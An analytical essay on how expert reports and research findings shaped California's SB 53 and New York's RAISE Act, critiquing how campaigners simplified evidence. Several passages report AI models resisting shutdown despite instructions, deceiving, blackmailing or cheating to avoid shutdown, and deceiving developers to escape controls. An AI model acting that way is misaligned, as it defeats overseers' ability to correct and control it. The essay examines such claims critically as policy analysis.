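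By both standards, an expert report influenced SB 53. Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, complaining that it lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked a group of experts for advice. They published their report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match it the next month. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to him. The assembly committee then added the audits because the experts had recommended outside assessments. But Wiener had wanted a law on catastrophic risk since at least 2024, so the experts probably had more influence on what the law said than on his decision to propose one. The audits were also removed in September despite the experts' advice.

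The committee's July analysis took care with evidence. It quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning that acting early on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, and that waiting may leave society unprepared. Including the first half of that warning suggests the committee was not only trying to frighten its members.

Campaigners for the two bills used shortened versions of research findings. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that supporters of the New York bill relied on OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice make a known biological threat. They also relied on the claim that models had prevented people from shutting them down, despite explicit instructions to allow it. This second claim simplifies the finding by leaving out which models did this, how often, and in what kind of test.

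The New York State Senate's press release on the RAISE Act lists sources that readers can check, including the International AI Safety Report, OpenAI's safety document for two of its models, and a *New York Times* story. These sources date from 2025, but Morgan Lewis traces the idea for the act to SB 1047, which California's legislature had passed the year before. The findings therefore supported an existing proposal. They may still have won over undecided legislators, but only interviews or records of the debate could show whether they did.

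In a press release from Encode, a campaign group that sponsored SB 53, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that advanced AI systems "can resort to deceptive behavior", such as blackmailing people or cheating, to prevent a shutdown or achieve other goals. The word "can" is accurate if a model has done this even once, but a reader might think it describes how models usually behave. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and knows the research well, but a quotation in a press release has little room for details.

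All of these short versions made AI sound dangerous, while Sacks and Krishnan used a simplified story that made it sound weak. In each case, the people using the story already held their position on regulation when the story appeared.

The text of SB 53 is more precise than the campaign for it. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Whoever drafted that clause knew that researchers had seen such deception in tests built to provoke it, and restored that qualification in the law.
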